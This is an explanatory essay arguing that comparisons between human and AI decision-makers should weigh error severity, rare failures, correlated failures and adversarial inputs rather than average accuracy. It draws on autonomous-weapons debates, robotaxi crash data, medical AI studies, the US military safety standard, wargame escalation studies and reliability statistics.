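# Average accuracy and rare severe errors in comparing human and AI decisions

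## What an average accuracy figure leaves out

Comparisons between human and AI decision-makers usually rest on average accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. This measure counts every mistake the same. It is easy to calculate and is enough for many jobs, but it leaves out most of the error profile, which covers how often a decision-maker errs, how badly, in which cases, and which others make the same mistakes. Two decision-makers with the same average accuracy can have very different error profiles. When decisions can kill, a more accurate decision-maker may even be more dangerous than a less accurate one, if its rarer mistakes are more severe.

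Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, raised the problem in a 2015 Defense One article, *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*. He imagined self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90 percent, but a human driver could easily have prevented the deaths that remained. How should anyone judge such cars?

American drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year at the time. Scharre supposes a 90 percent reduction, which would leave about 3,000 deaths, all in crashes where the car hits something that any reasonably alert person would have braked for. Returning to human drivers would spare those 3,000 people but kill 30,000 others, so if every death counts the same, the 90 percent figure is enough to choose all-machine driving over all-human driving. It doesn't show whether a mixture would do better still, with the machine driving and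 a person taking over only in the cases the machine gets wrong. That depends on whether anyone can recognise those cases in time, which the percentage doesn't measure.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of those miles and counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That average overstates the reduction in San Francisco, which was only 35 percent, compared with 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for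 Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

Scharre then turned from cars to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has switched them on. He wrote that such a weapon could perform perfectly 99.99 percent of the time and fail quite badly in the rest. Over 10,000 decisions, it would make one mistake, while a human crew that is right 99 percent of the time would make 100. If the weapon's one mistake does as much harm as 200 of the crew's, it does twice as much damage overall. The figure of 200 is invented, but any machine that errs a hundred times less often than people is safer only if its average mistake does less than a hundred times as much harm as theirs.

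### Four things behind the average

An average accuracy figure leaves out how bad the errors are. A plain count of crashes gives a scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian the same weight. In Waymo's own figures, its robotaxis have 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers and 95 percent fewer with serious injury or worse, so a count that ignored severity would understate their advantage. With weapons, accounting for severity may well reduce the AI's advantage instead. A severe error, meaning one that does many times the harm of an ordinary error, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft, can outweigh a large lead in average accuracy.

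An average accuracy figure can also leave out rare faults. If a fault occurs about once in a million encounters, a trial of 10,000 encounters has a 99 percent chance of missing it, in which case the fault doesn't lower the machine's score. Over five million cases in service, the machine would fail about five times. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre compares this to a lottery, where any one ticket is almost sure to lose but somebody still wins. He notes that there were millions of occasions for such a mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

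An average accuracy figure also leaves out whether errors happen together. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, several Waymo cars got stuck and blocked traffic, and the company paused its service in the city, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. On the Fourth of July that year, dozens of the cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power, and one carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, though nobody was hurt, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes many decision-makers, or many copies of one system, fail at the same time. Human drivers in the same flood have different cars, habits and nerves, and they do not all make the same mistake at the same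 corner. A crash rate per million miles averages the days when many cars fail with the days when few do, so it doesn't show whether failures happened together. Regulators evidently look at more than the rate, since California had barred the fleet from its freeways the day before the storm after a series of safety incidents, as Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reported.

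Finally, an enemy may be able to cause the errors. Hardly anyone on the road is trying to make a robotaxi crash, so its past record is a fair guide to next month. A sentry gun, however, might overlook people under a certain kind of blanket. Almost nobody walks about like that in ordinary life, so the gun errs in only 0.01 percent of cases. Once the enemy finds out, every attacker brings a blanket, and its error rate against attackers rises to nearly 100 percent. The blanket is an adversarial input, which is an object, image, signal or behaviour that someone designs to make a system misjudge. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American AI policy advocacy group ARI, lists such inputs with poisoned training data, electronic warfare and behavioural manipulation as ways to turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy into a weakness.

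### Where the person stands, and two ways to be wrong

Whether a human can do anything about these errors depends on the job the human has. Scharre distinguishes three arrangements:

- **Semi-autonomous operation**, or "human in the loop". The machine performs a task, then stops and waits until a person approves before it continues.
- **Supervised autonomous operation**, or "human on the loop". The machine carries on unless the person watching steps in to stop it.
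- **Fully autonomous operation**, or "human out of the loop". Nobody can watch the machine and intervene in time. A household thermostat works this way while its owner is on holiday: the owner learns how it behaved on coming home.

A human check is a person who must approve, or may stop, what the machine proposes, and a fully autonomous system has no such person. These labels describe a system's design, but speed can make a human check ineffective in practice. Scharre gives the example of a passenger who could in principle grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic but is not paying attention, which he calls "merely the illusion of control". Being able to take the wheel may still be useful in a slow car with an alert driver. ARI is more pessimistic and expects supervision "on the loop" to decay into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions.

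Mistakes also differ in direction, since a weapon can fire when it shouldn't or fail to fire when it should. Nuclear planners call the tension between these errors the "always/never dilemma", as Scharre explains in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president or another proper authority gives the order and must never go off otherwise, but many of the safeguards against an accidental launch also make an ordered one harder. Air defence faces the same tension on a smaller scale. Kelsey Atherton writes in *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, for Brookings, that a person in the firing sequence is there to prevent mistaken shootdowns but also adds delay and makes it more likely that a real missile gets through.

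A person with a veto can stop a wrong shot but cannot add one that the machine never proposed, and a mistaken veto or a late approval causes a missed shot. Average accuracy combines wrong shots and missed shots in one figure, although which is worse depends on the situation. The disaster may be a missed shot when a battery is under missile attack, or a needless one when the sky is full of friendly aircraft.

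### The case that insisting on humans costs lives

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen and an adviser to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare the machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on that reasoning. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and angry, and subject to biases that training barely reduces. He cites an experiment in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six realistic 18-minute scenarios. They neglected base rates, meaning how common each kind of aircraft was, and gave most weight to evidence that supported the conclusion they reached. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

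Heller quotes an estimate that 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq came from misidentifying civilians. He argues that the laws of war mostly require an attacker to recognise outward signs, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag, which machines can learn to do. If machines become better at this than soldiers, any rule that requires a soldier to take part in the decision will lead to some civilian deaths that could have been avoided. In his view, having a human supervise the machine does not solve this, because supervisors trust the machine too much or too little. "Humans are the problem, not the solution," he writes. He answers the concern that enemies will deceive machines by pointing out that fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and would have stopped long ago if soldiers could see through the disguise.

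Heller wants people to certify weapons before a battle instead of controlling them during it. People with time to think would choose a lawful target or class of target and make sure that the weapon can do the job at least as well as soldiers would. This is a serious proposal, and much depends on what "at least as well" means. One piece of his evidence that machines already match people at recognition is a commercial system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 percent accuracy. Image recognition has improved considerably since then, but that figure is an average from a test that involved no enemy, and a certificate based on such a figure would not address any of the four matters above.

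Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reached a similar conclusion earlier and with more reservations. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he starts from the fact that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether a figure in a doorway is armed has a reason to shoot first, whereas a robot can wait or move closer, even if it may be destroyed. A robot also need not feel anger or fear, can carry sensors that no person has, and can be free of the habit of bending new information to fit existing beliefs. Arkin thinks this habit contributed to the downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook it for an attacker. He writes that if robots came to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, there might even be a moral duty to use them.

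Arkin expects this "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations, with the robots working alongside soldiers. His own prototype had run only in simulation, and he supported a moratorium in the meantime. He has also denied being in favour of such weapons at all, but he finds the present toll among civilians unacceptable. Still, his comparison is between averages. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he bases his confidence on the fact that soldiers' compliance with the law, "on average", leaves much to be desired. That may be true, but it does not show whether soldiers or robots make the worst mistakes.

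### The case that a human limits the damage

Scharre grants that humans make mistakes in war and commit atrocities on purpose, and he thinks machines may well do better under normal conditions. He worries about what happens outside those conditions, where a machine keeps following its programming. He argues that a person who can step in keeps one failure from turning into many, though the operator may notice the problem only after the first wrong shot. He favors combining humans and machines, with automation for some tasks and people as "human circuit breakers" for when it goes wrong.

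Scharre's favourite example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov knew that the system was new and thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The story is weak evidence because it is a single case, remembered because it ended well, and Petrov himself later put the odds of a false alarm at about even. When the interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested that a present-day language model might have reasoned its way to the same answer, Scharre agreed that it might, and asked how reliably. Nobody can check this the way a company can test a self-driving car on real roads, because nobody has data on what a real surprise nuclear attack looks like.

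In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who commanded a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes authorising fire in 2009 after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all supported the same conclusion. The fire hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. He thinks a machine that flagged contradictions might have helped him, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that a person has to decide in a ruined street, where a crouching child may be playing or planting a bomb. Heller could use the same episode to argue the opposite, since it shows an elite unit with every advantage getting it wrong. Ramos answers that machines compute and do not judge, but that claim about how they work does not establish how often a machine or a person would shoot the child.

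The disagreement is over measurable quantities. In the earlier example, the machine errs once in 10,000 decisions, causing a loss of 200. If a person must approve each decision, the catch rate is the share of the machine's errors of a given kind that this check stops. At a catch rate of 50 percent for this severe error, the check prevents an average loss of 100 per 10,000 decisions. If the person also blocks 150 correct decisions, at a loss of 1 each, the loss from these needless overrides exceeds the loss prevented. At a catch rate of 80 percent, the check prevents an average loss of 160, slightly more than the 150 lost to overrides.

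So Heller and Arkin would have to show that the machine's whole error profile beats the soldier's, including failures that are rare, that strike many copies at once or that an enemy provokes, and that a human check would stop too few of the severe ones to be worth its price. Scharre and Ramos would have to show that real people, at real speed, do stop severe errors, and that this saves more lives than delay, needless overrides and ordinary human misidentification cost. Scharre's version carries a further condition. A person who limits damage needs a failure that unfolds over time, and against a single irrevocable shot the only useful check is one that comes before it. (Some critics hold that a human must decide to kill even if more people die as a result, and no count of errors will answer them.)

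To compare human and AI decisions, evaluators must first list the possible errors and estimate the harm each would cause, then estimate how often the rare ones happen and find out which affect many copies of the AI, or both the human and the AI, at once. Next, they must examine ways of combining the two judgments, run trials with deliberate deception, and measure which errors the human check catches. They can choose a decision rule, and say when a loss of average accuracy is worth accepting, only after these steps.

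## Listing the possible errors and setting their costs

A loss table replaces the single accuracy figure with a list of the mistakes a decision-maker can make, how often it makes each one, and what each one costs. Evaluators should list wrong actions and wrong omissions separately, because a system can be careful about one and careless about the other. For an air-defence battery, the list might begin like this:

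| | Ordinary error | Severe error |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong action** | The battery wastes an interceptor on a decoy | The battery shoots down a friendly aircraft or an airliner |
| **Wrong omission** | A small drone gets through and damages a shed | A missile gets through and hits a barracks |

An accuracy score counts all four alike, so similar scores can hide different errors. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and five language models whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Judged against the majority view of three physicians, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was right 91.7 percent of the time and the physicians 90.5 percent. But most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. That error does little harm in a clinic with open appointments, but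 it does more in one with a long queue. The models' accuracy also depended on how the patient wrote. When the researchers reworded the cases in a more emotional, colloquial tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points.

### A worked example

Once the errors are on the list, evaluators sort them by severity and give each level a price. The unit doesn't matter, so let an ordinary error cost 1 and a severe error cost 100. Suppose that a machine errs on 1 percent of decisions and a human on 3 percent. Severe errors make up 0.05 percentage points of the machine's 1 percent, but only 0.005 points of the human's 3 percent. Over 100,000 decisions, these invented rates give:

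| | Ordinary errors | Severe errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | 950 | 50 | 950 + 5,000 = 5,950 |
| **Human** | 2,995 | 5 | 2,995 + 500 = 3,495 |

The expected loss is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. It is therefore 0.0595 per decision for the machine and about 0.035 for the human. The machine's expected loss is 70 percent higher, although it makes a third as many mistakes.

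This result depends on the price of 100. To see how much, call the price of a severe error *w* and write out both losses:

- Machine: 0.0095 + 0.0005*w*
- Human: 0.02995 + 0.00005*w*

The two are equal when 0.00045*w* = 0.02045, which gives a break-even weight of *w* = 45.4. The machine is the better choice if a severe error is less than about 45 times as bad as an ordinary one, and the human is better if it is more than that. Over 100,000 decisions, choosing the machine avoids 2,045 ordinary errors and adds 45 severe ones, which is about 45 fewer ordinary errors for each additional severe error.

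In general, the break-even weight is the human's ordinary error rate minus the machine's, divided by the machine's severe error rate minus the human's. It exists only if one makes fewer ordinary errors and the other makes fewer severe ones. If the machine makes fewer of both, it does better however heavily severe errors are weighted.

The break-even weight is very sensitive to the machine's severe error rate. If that rate were 0.02 percent of decisions instead of 0.05 percent, and the machine's total error rate stayed at 1 percent, the break-even weight would rise from 45 to 134.

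The table also needs a row for doing nothing. A battery that never fires will never hit an airliner, but it will let every missile through. Suppose one radar contact in 1,000 is a missile that would hit a barracks, which counts as a loss of 100. Never firing then loses an average of 0.1 per decision, which is worse than either the machine or the human. If only one contact in 10,000 is such a missile, never firing loses 0.01. With the same error rates as before, the best choice would then be to leave the battery switched off, and anyone who compared only the machine and the human would miss it.

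### The NOHARM study

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built a loss table of this kind from real medical cases. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists, and changed details to protect the patients. They then added ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the right answer, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Language models suggested good and bad things a doctor might do in each case, and physicians condensed these into 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians rated every action, producing 12,747 ratings.

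The rating scale runs from 1 to 9 and covers the possible harm both from leaving an action out and from taking it. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, an 8 moderate harm and a 7 mild harm. A 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, a 2 moderate harm and a 3 mild harm. Scores from 4 to 6 are for actions that could reasonably be taken or left out. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

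In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug but wanted to continue the treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cancelled the next dose and called in her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead with the dose but gave it more slowly, with drugs to dampen a reaction.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, and the clinical tools did best. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases. Even the worst system was therefore safer than no advice, so a hospital that banned it without providing a specialist instead might make its patients worse off.

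Omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors, so a doctor who checked the answers only by striking out bad suggestions would leave most of these errors in place. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the language model that did the grading often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items were advice to the patient or follow-up appointments. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real clinics.

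They then ran a randomized study with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The score rewarded plans that covered the needed actions and avoided harmful ones, with more weight on the severe errors. Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but those working with GPT-5.4 still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the chat sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and they often left out good recommendations that it had given them. (Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much, is the opposite failing.)

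This is evidence against the human, because the physicians had the final say and discarded part of the machine's advice. It is also evidence for combining the two, because adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced a higher score than either achieved alone. However, the score mixes errors of every severity, so a lower score doesn't prove that the physicians made more severe errors than the machines.

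*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a Google study by Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), graded treatment plans on four levels. The worst level was for plans that gave a drug the patient must not have, set an unsafe dose or missed a sign of a life-threatening condition. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented patients, and 2 percent of their plans fell into the worst level. This dropped to 1 percent after the physicians saw an AI's recommendation and revised their plans. For seven of Google's Gemini models, tested alone on 3,200 cases, the rate was between 0.18 and 0.87 percent.

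If those numbers hold up, AI makes fewer ordinary errors and fewer severe ones, so it ranks ahead of the doctors however the two kinds of error are weighted. But 2 percent of 200 plans is only four plans. More than half of the cases came from hospital or specialist medicine, outside the physicians' usual work, and the grader was a Gemini model, although it gave the same grade as physicians in 89 percent of a sample. The study is too small to show that doctors make more severe errors than AI, but it is a good reason not to assume that they make fewer.

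### How the US military sorts severity and probability

Weapons engineers have their own way of sorting errors. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is the American standard for system safety, and it defines risk as a combination of how severe a mishap would be and how likely it is. It has four categories of severity:

- **Catastrophic**: death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
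- **Critical**: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- **Marginal**: an injury that costs at least one day of work, moderate and reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible**: anything less.

Engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is and read off a risk level:

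| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Probable** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| **Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Improbable** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. A catastrophic hazard that is improbable still counts as a medium risk, and engineers can remove it from the table only by eliminating it, which warnings and training are never enough to do.

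The current version of the standard is Change 1 of September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). It added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction to include requirements for reducing it in a system's specifications. Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the aim was to encourage features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. The other changes were minor.

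This table is useful for sorting hazards but has gaps as a loss table. The top category has no upper limit, so a mishap that kills one soldier and one that kills 300 airline passengers both count as catastrophic. Anyone comparing decision-makers in air defence would need at least one more level. The standard also defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. That clearly includes shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake, but it may not include the deaths of soldiers hit by an enemy missile that the battery failed to stop, so evaluators may have to add errors of omission themselves.

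The labels also leave room for judgement. U.S. Air Force safety rules for one test complex relabel the standard's "Serious" risks as "Medium". The head of a group or division may accept a "Medium" risk without going to the complex's commander.

Engineers can rarely work out how likely software is to fail, and they cannot rely on past records to do so, so the standard classifies software by how much control it has instead of by probability. Software in the highest category, "autonomous", controls hardware that could cause harm, and nobody can be relied on to detect a fault and step in before the mishap. The next category, "semi-autonomous", leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, which is closer to what Scharre calls supervised operation. In the third, a person or another system must complete the command, and there are independent backups.

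If autonomous software could cause a catastrophic or critical mishap, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If they don't, the project must record a high risk, and its manager must either fund the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. If software in the third category poses a catastrophic hazard, engineers may skip only the code analysis.

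These rules determine how thoroughly engineers should look for faults. They don't provide a failure rate, and the Department of Defense states that its software table is not an assessment of risk. So an evaluator can use the standard's severity categories but has to find the machine's error rates elsewhere.

The standard also ranks the ways to reduce a hazard. The best is to eliminate it through design, and the last resort is a group of measures that includes procedures and training. Engineers should avoid relying on that group alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. A human check that works only because the operator is well trained looks weak by this ranking.

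### Scoring escalation in wargames

In a political crisis, it is often unclear which choice was a mistake, so researchers score how aggressive each choice is. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with groups of students at American universities in four simulated crises, which were about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. The models got the same briefings and menus of actions as the students. In each round, every player chose one economic, one security and one political action, each with a severity level on a six-step scale from "Low" to "Extreme".

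The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, and only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Any mismatch lowers these figures equally, whether a model sends a slightly firmer protest or starts a blockade, but the severity scale can be used to distinguish them. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round. The increase was moderate for the students, sharpest for Gemini and Claude, and comparatively small for ChatGPT.

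The comparison does not justify the conclusion that Gemini and Claude are more dangerous than people. A severe action may be the right one, and the students were not experienced commanders. The comparison also covered only 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second. The six steps rank actions by severity but do not measure how much harm each one does. Nobody has shown that an action on the sixth step does twice as much harm as one on the third, so an average severity score is not an expected loss.

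Even on a finer scale, the distance between two points may not reflect the difference in harm. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models moved up and down a ladder on which 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is strategic nuclear war. Claude typically peaked at around 850. The step from there to 1,000 is only 150 points, but it could mean many millions of deaths. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because of an accident built into the simulation, not by choice. A loss table should list such accidents separately from bad decisions, even though the war would do the same harm.

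### Whether the weights are arbitrary

One objection to this method is that the evaluator has to make up the weight given to each error. Nobody can look up how many wasted interceptors are as bad as one destroyed airliner, and the weight the evaluator chooses may determine whether the human or the AI scores better.

In the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. They tried many combinations and picked one where small changes to the weights hardly affected the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. In the worked example, the machine has a lower loss per decision than the human with a weight of 24 (0.0215 versus 0.031), but a higher loss with a weight of 100.

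The break-even weight makes the objection much less serious, because people only have to agree on whether a severe error is worse than about 45 ordinary ones, not on an exact price. Sometimes that is easy. Suppose an ordinary error wastes a $1 million interceptor and a severe error destroys an airliner with 200 people on board. The American safety standard puts a single death in the same category as a loss of $10 million or more. At $10 million per life, the deaths alone cost as much as 2,000 interceptors. To prefer the machine, one would have to value each life at less than about $230,000. Hardly anyone would defend that, so the human should make the decisions.

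But now suppose that an ordinary error kills one civilian and a severe error kills ten. The weight is then 10, far below 45. Over 100,000 decisions, the machine kills 1,450 people and the human kills 3,045. Someone who insisted on the human because the machine makes ten times as many severe errors would be accepting almost 1,600 additional deaths. This is the kind of case that worries Heller, and here he would be right. (Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, beyond their expected loss, and their supporters would have to say whether avoiding 45 of the larger disasters is worth that many lives.)

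Some cases will be close. If the severe error destroys an uncrewed aircraft worth $50 million and the ordinary one still wastes a $1 million interceptor, the weight is 50, just above the break-even of 45. The human is then slightly better, but only if the machine really makes severe errors in 0.05 percent of its decisions. At 0.02 percent, the break-even would be 134 and the machine would be clearly better. In such a case, the evaluators should get a better estimate of the machine's severe error rate rather than argue further about the price of the aircraft.

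## Estimating how often rare severe errors happen

The severe error rates in the worked example were invented. Evaluators have to measure the real ones, and an ordinary test set has too few cases to do this well. A machine that makes a severe error in 0.02 percent of its decisions has an 82 percent chance of completing a 1,000-case test without one. A machine that makes severe errors a quarter as often has a 95 percent chance. Usually neither machine makes a severe error during the test, so the evaluator can't tell them apart. Yet 1,000 cases are enough to measure average accuracy, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points for a score of 99 percent.

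### The rule of three

A clean test does put a ceiling on the error rate. Let *p* be the probability of a severe error on any one case, and suppose that the cases are independent, so that an error on one makes an error on the next no more likely. The probability of getting through *n* cases without an error is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5 percent:

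(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

If there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate could also be far below the bound, or even zero. For 99 percent confidence, the bound with no failures is about 4.6/*n*. The 95 percent bound rises to about 4.7/*n* if the machine fails once during the test and 6.3/*n* if it fails twice.

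If a machine makes no severe errors in a test of 10,000 cases, the upper bound on its severe error rate is 0.03 percent, or about one in 3,300. At that rate, it would make about 300 severe errors in a million decisions.

Whether this is good enough depends on how heavily the loss table weights severe errors. In the worked example, the human made severe errors in 0.005 percent of decisions. Suppose that figure is right, the machine still errs on 1 percent of decisions overall, and its severe error rate is unknown. If a severe error is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, the machine has the lower expected loss as long as its severe error rate is below about 0.025 percent. About 12,000 cases without a severe error would show that. If a severe error is 2,000 times as bad, as with the airliner and the interceptors, it takes about 50,000. No weight requires more than 60,000, because that many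 cases bring the upper bound on the machine's severe error rate down to the human's rate.

### What the driving record has settled

Driving illustrates the rule of three well, because driverless cars have covered many miles and the human death rate is well known. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, started from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under this rule, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

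That was the best case, with no deaths. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20 percent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's driverless cars had covered 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving that the cars were safe, as measured by deaths, before selling them.

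They were right about testing before release, but the miles have come since, from paying passengers. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are almost exactly the distance in RAND's best case. The company's comparison with human drivers in the same areas rests on these rates:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury or death** | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
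| **Airbag deployed in any vehicle** | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| **Any reported injury** | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Chance cannot explain any of these differences. The top row corresponds to three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for the uncertainty in a count as small as three, the reduction is at least about 85 percent. The machine also had clearly fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (93 percent fewer), cyclists (86 percent fewer) and motorcyclists (82 percent fewer).

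Some comparisons are still inconclusive. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13 for human drivers, a gap that could be due to chance. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes because there were none in 8.6 million miles. But by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about one time in seven. The result is solid in Los Angeles, where the cars drove 67 million miles without a serious crash, because the upper bound there is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15.

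Deaths are not settled either. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a significant result and does not report fatal crashes separately. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. So even a record with no deaths would only just match the human rate at 95 percent confidence, and a single death would raise the bound to about 1.7 per 100 million miles. The strong result for serious injuries doesn't close this gap. If each of Waymo's three serious crashes had killed one person, its death rate would have been no better than the national average. (The national rate is only a rough yardstick, since it includes freeways and country roads.)

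There are still good reasons to expect fewer deaths. Speeding, drunk driving and phone use are among the main causes of fatal crashes, and the cars do none of these. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But these were all crashes that human drivers had been in, so the simulation can't show whether the software would cause kinds of fatal crashes that humans don't.

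Such a comparison must use the same unit for both rates. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make a fleet that drives as well as people look about 75 percent worse.

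### Why testing cannot establish the lowest rates

Engineers met this problem long before driverless cars, in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli worked through it at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Designers of such systems may require a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Few projects can afford to test more than ten copies, but even with 10,000 running side by side, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. To show by the rule of three that the system meets the requirement, they would need about three times as long with no failure at all.

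Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model. Programmers test the software until it fails, fix the bug, test again, and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as they removed six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, they would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal. But the last bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

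Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, reached the same conclusion in the same year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". For example, suppose an evaluator has no idea of a system's failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely, and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing. Each possible rate *r* now has a weight proportional to e^(−*rt*), and the chance of surviving another *t* hours at that rate is also e^(−*rt*). The weighted average of that chance over all rates is exactly one half. So after a year without failure, the evaluator should give only even odds on a second.

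Testers can still measure how often an AI decision-maker makes severe errors. The NASA result concerns failure rates below about one in ten million per hour, in systems that handle ten or more inputs every second. The worked example needs 60,000 clean cases, which is easily feasible. Butler and Finelli also note an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives only one input a day in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. An air-defence battery that makes a few firing decisions a day is closer to this case than to a flight computer. Testing is then limited by the work of supplying realistic cases and establishing the right answer to each, rather than by the time needed to run them.

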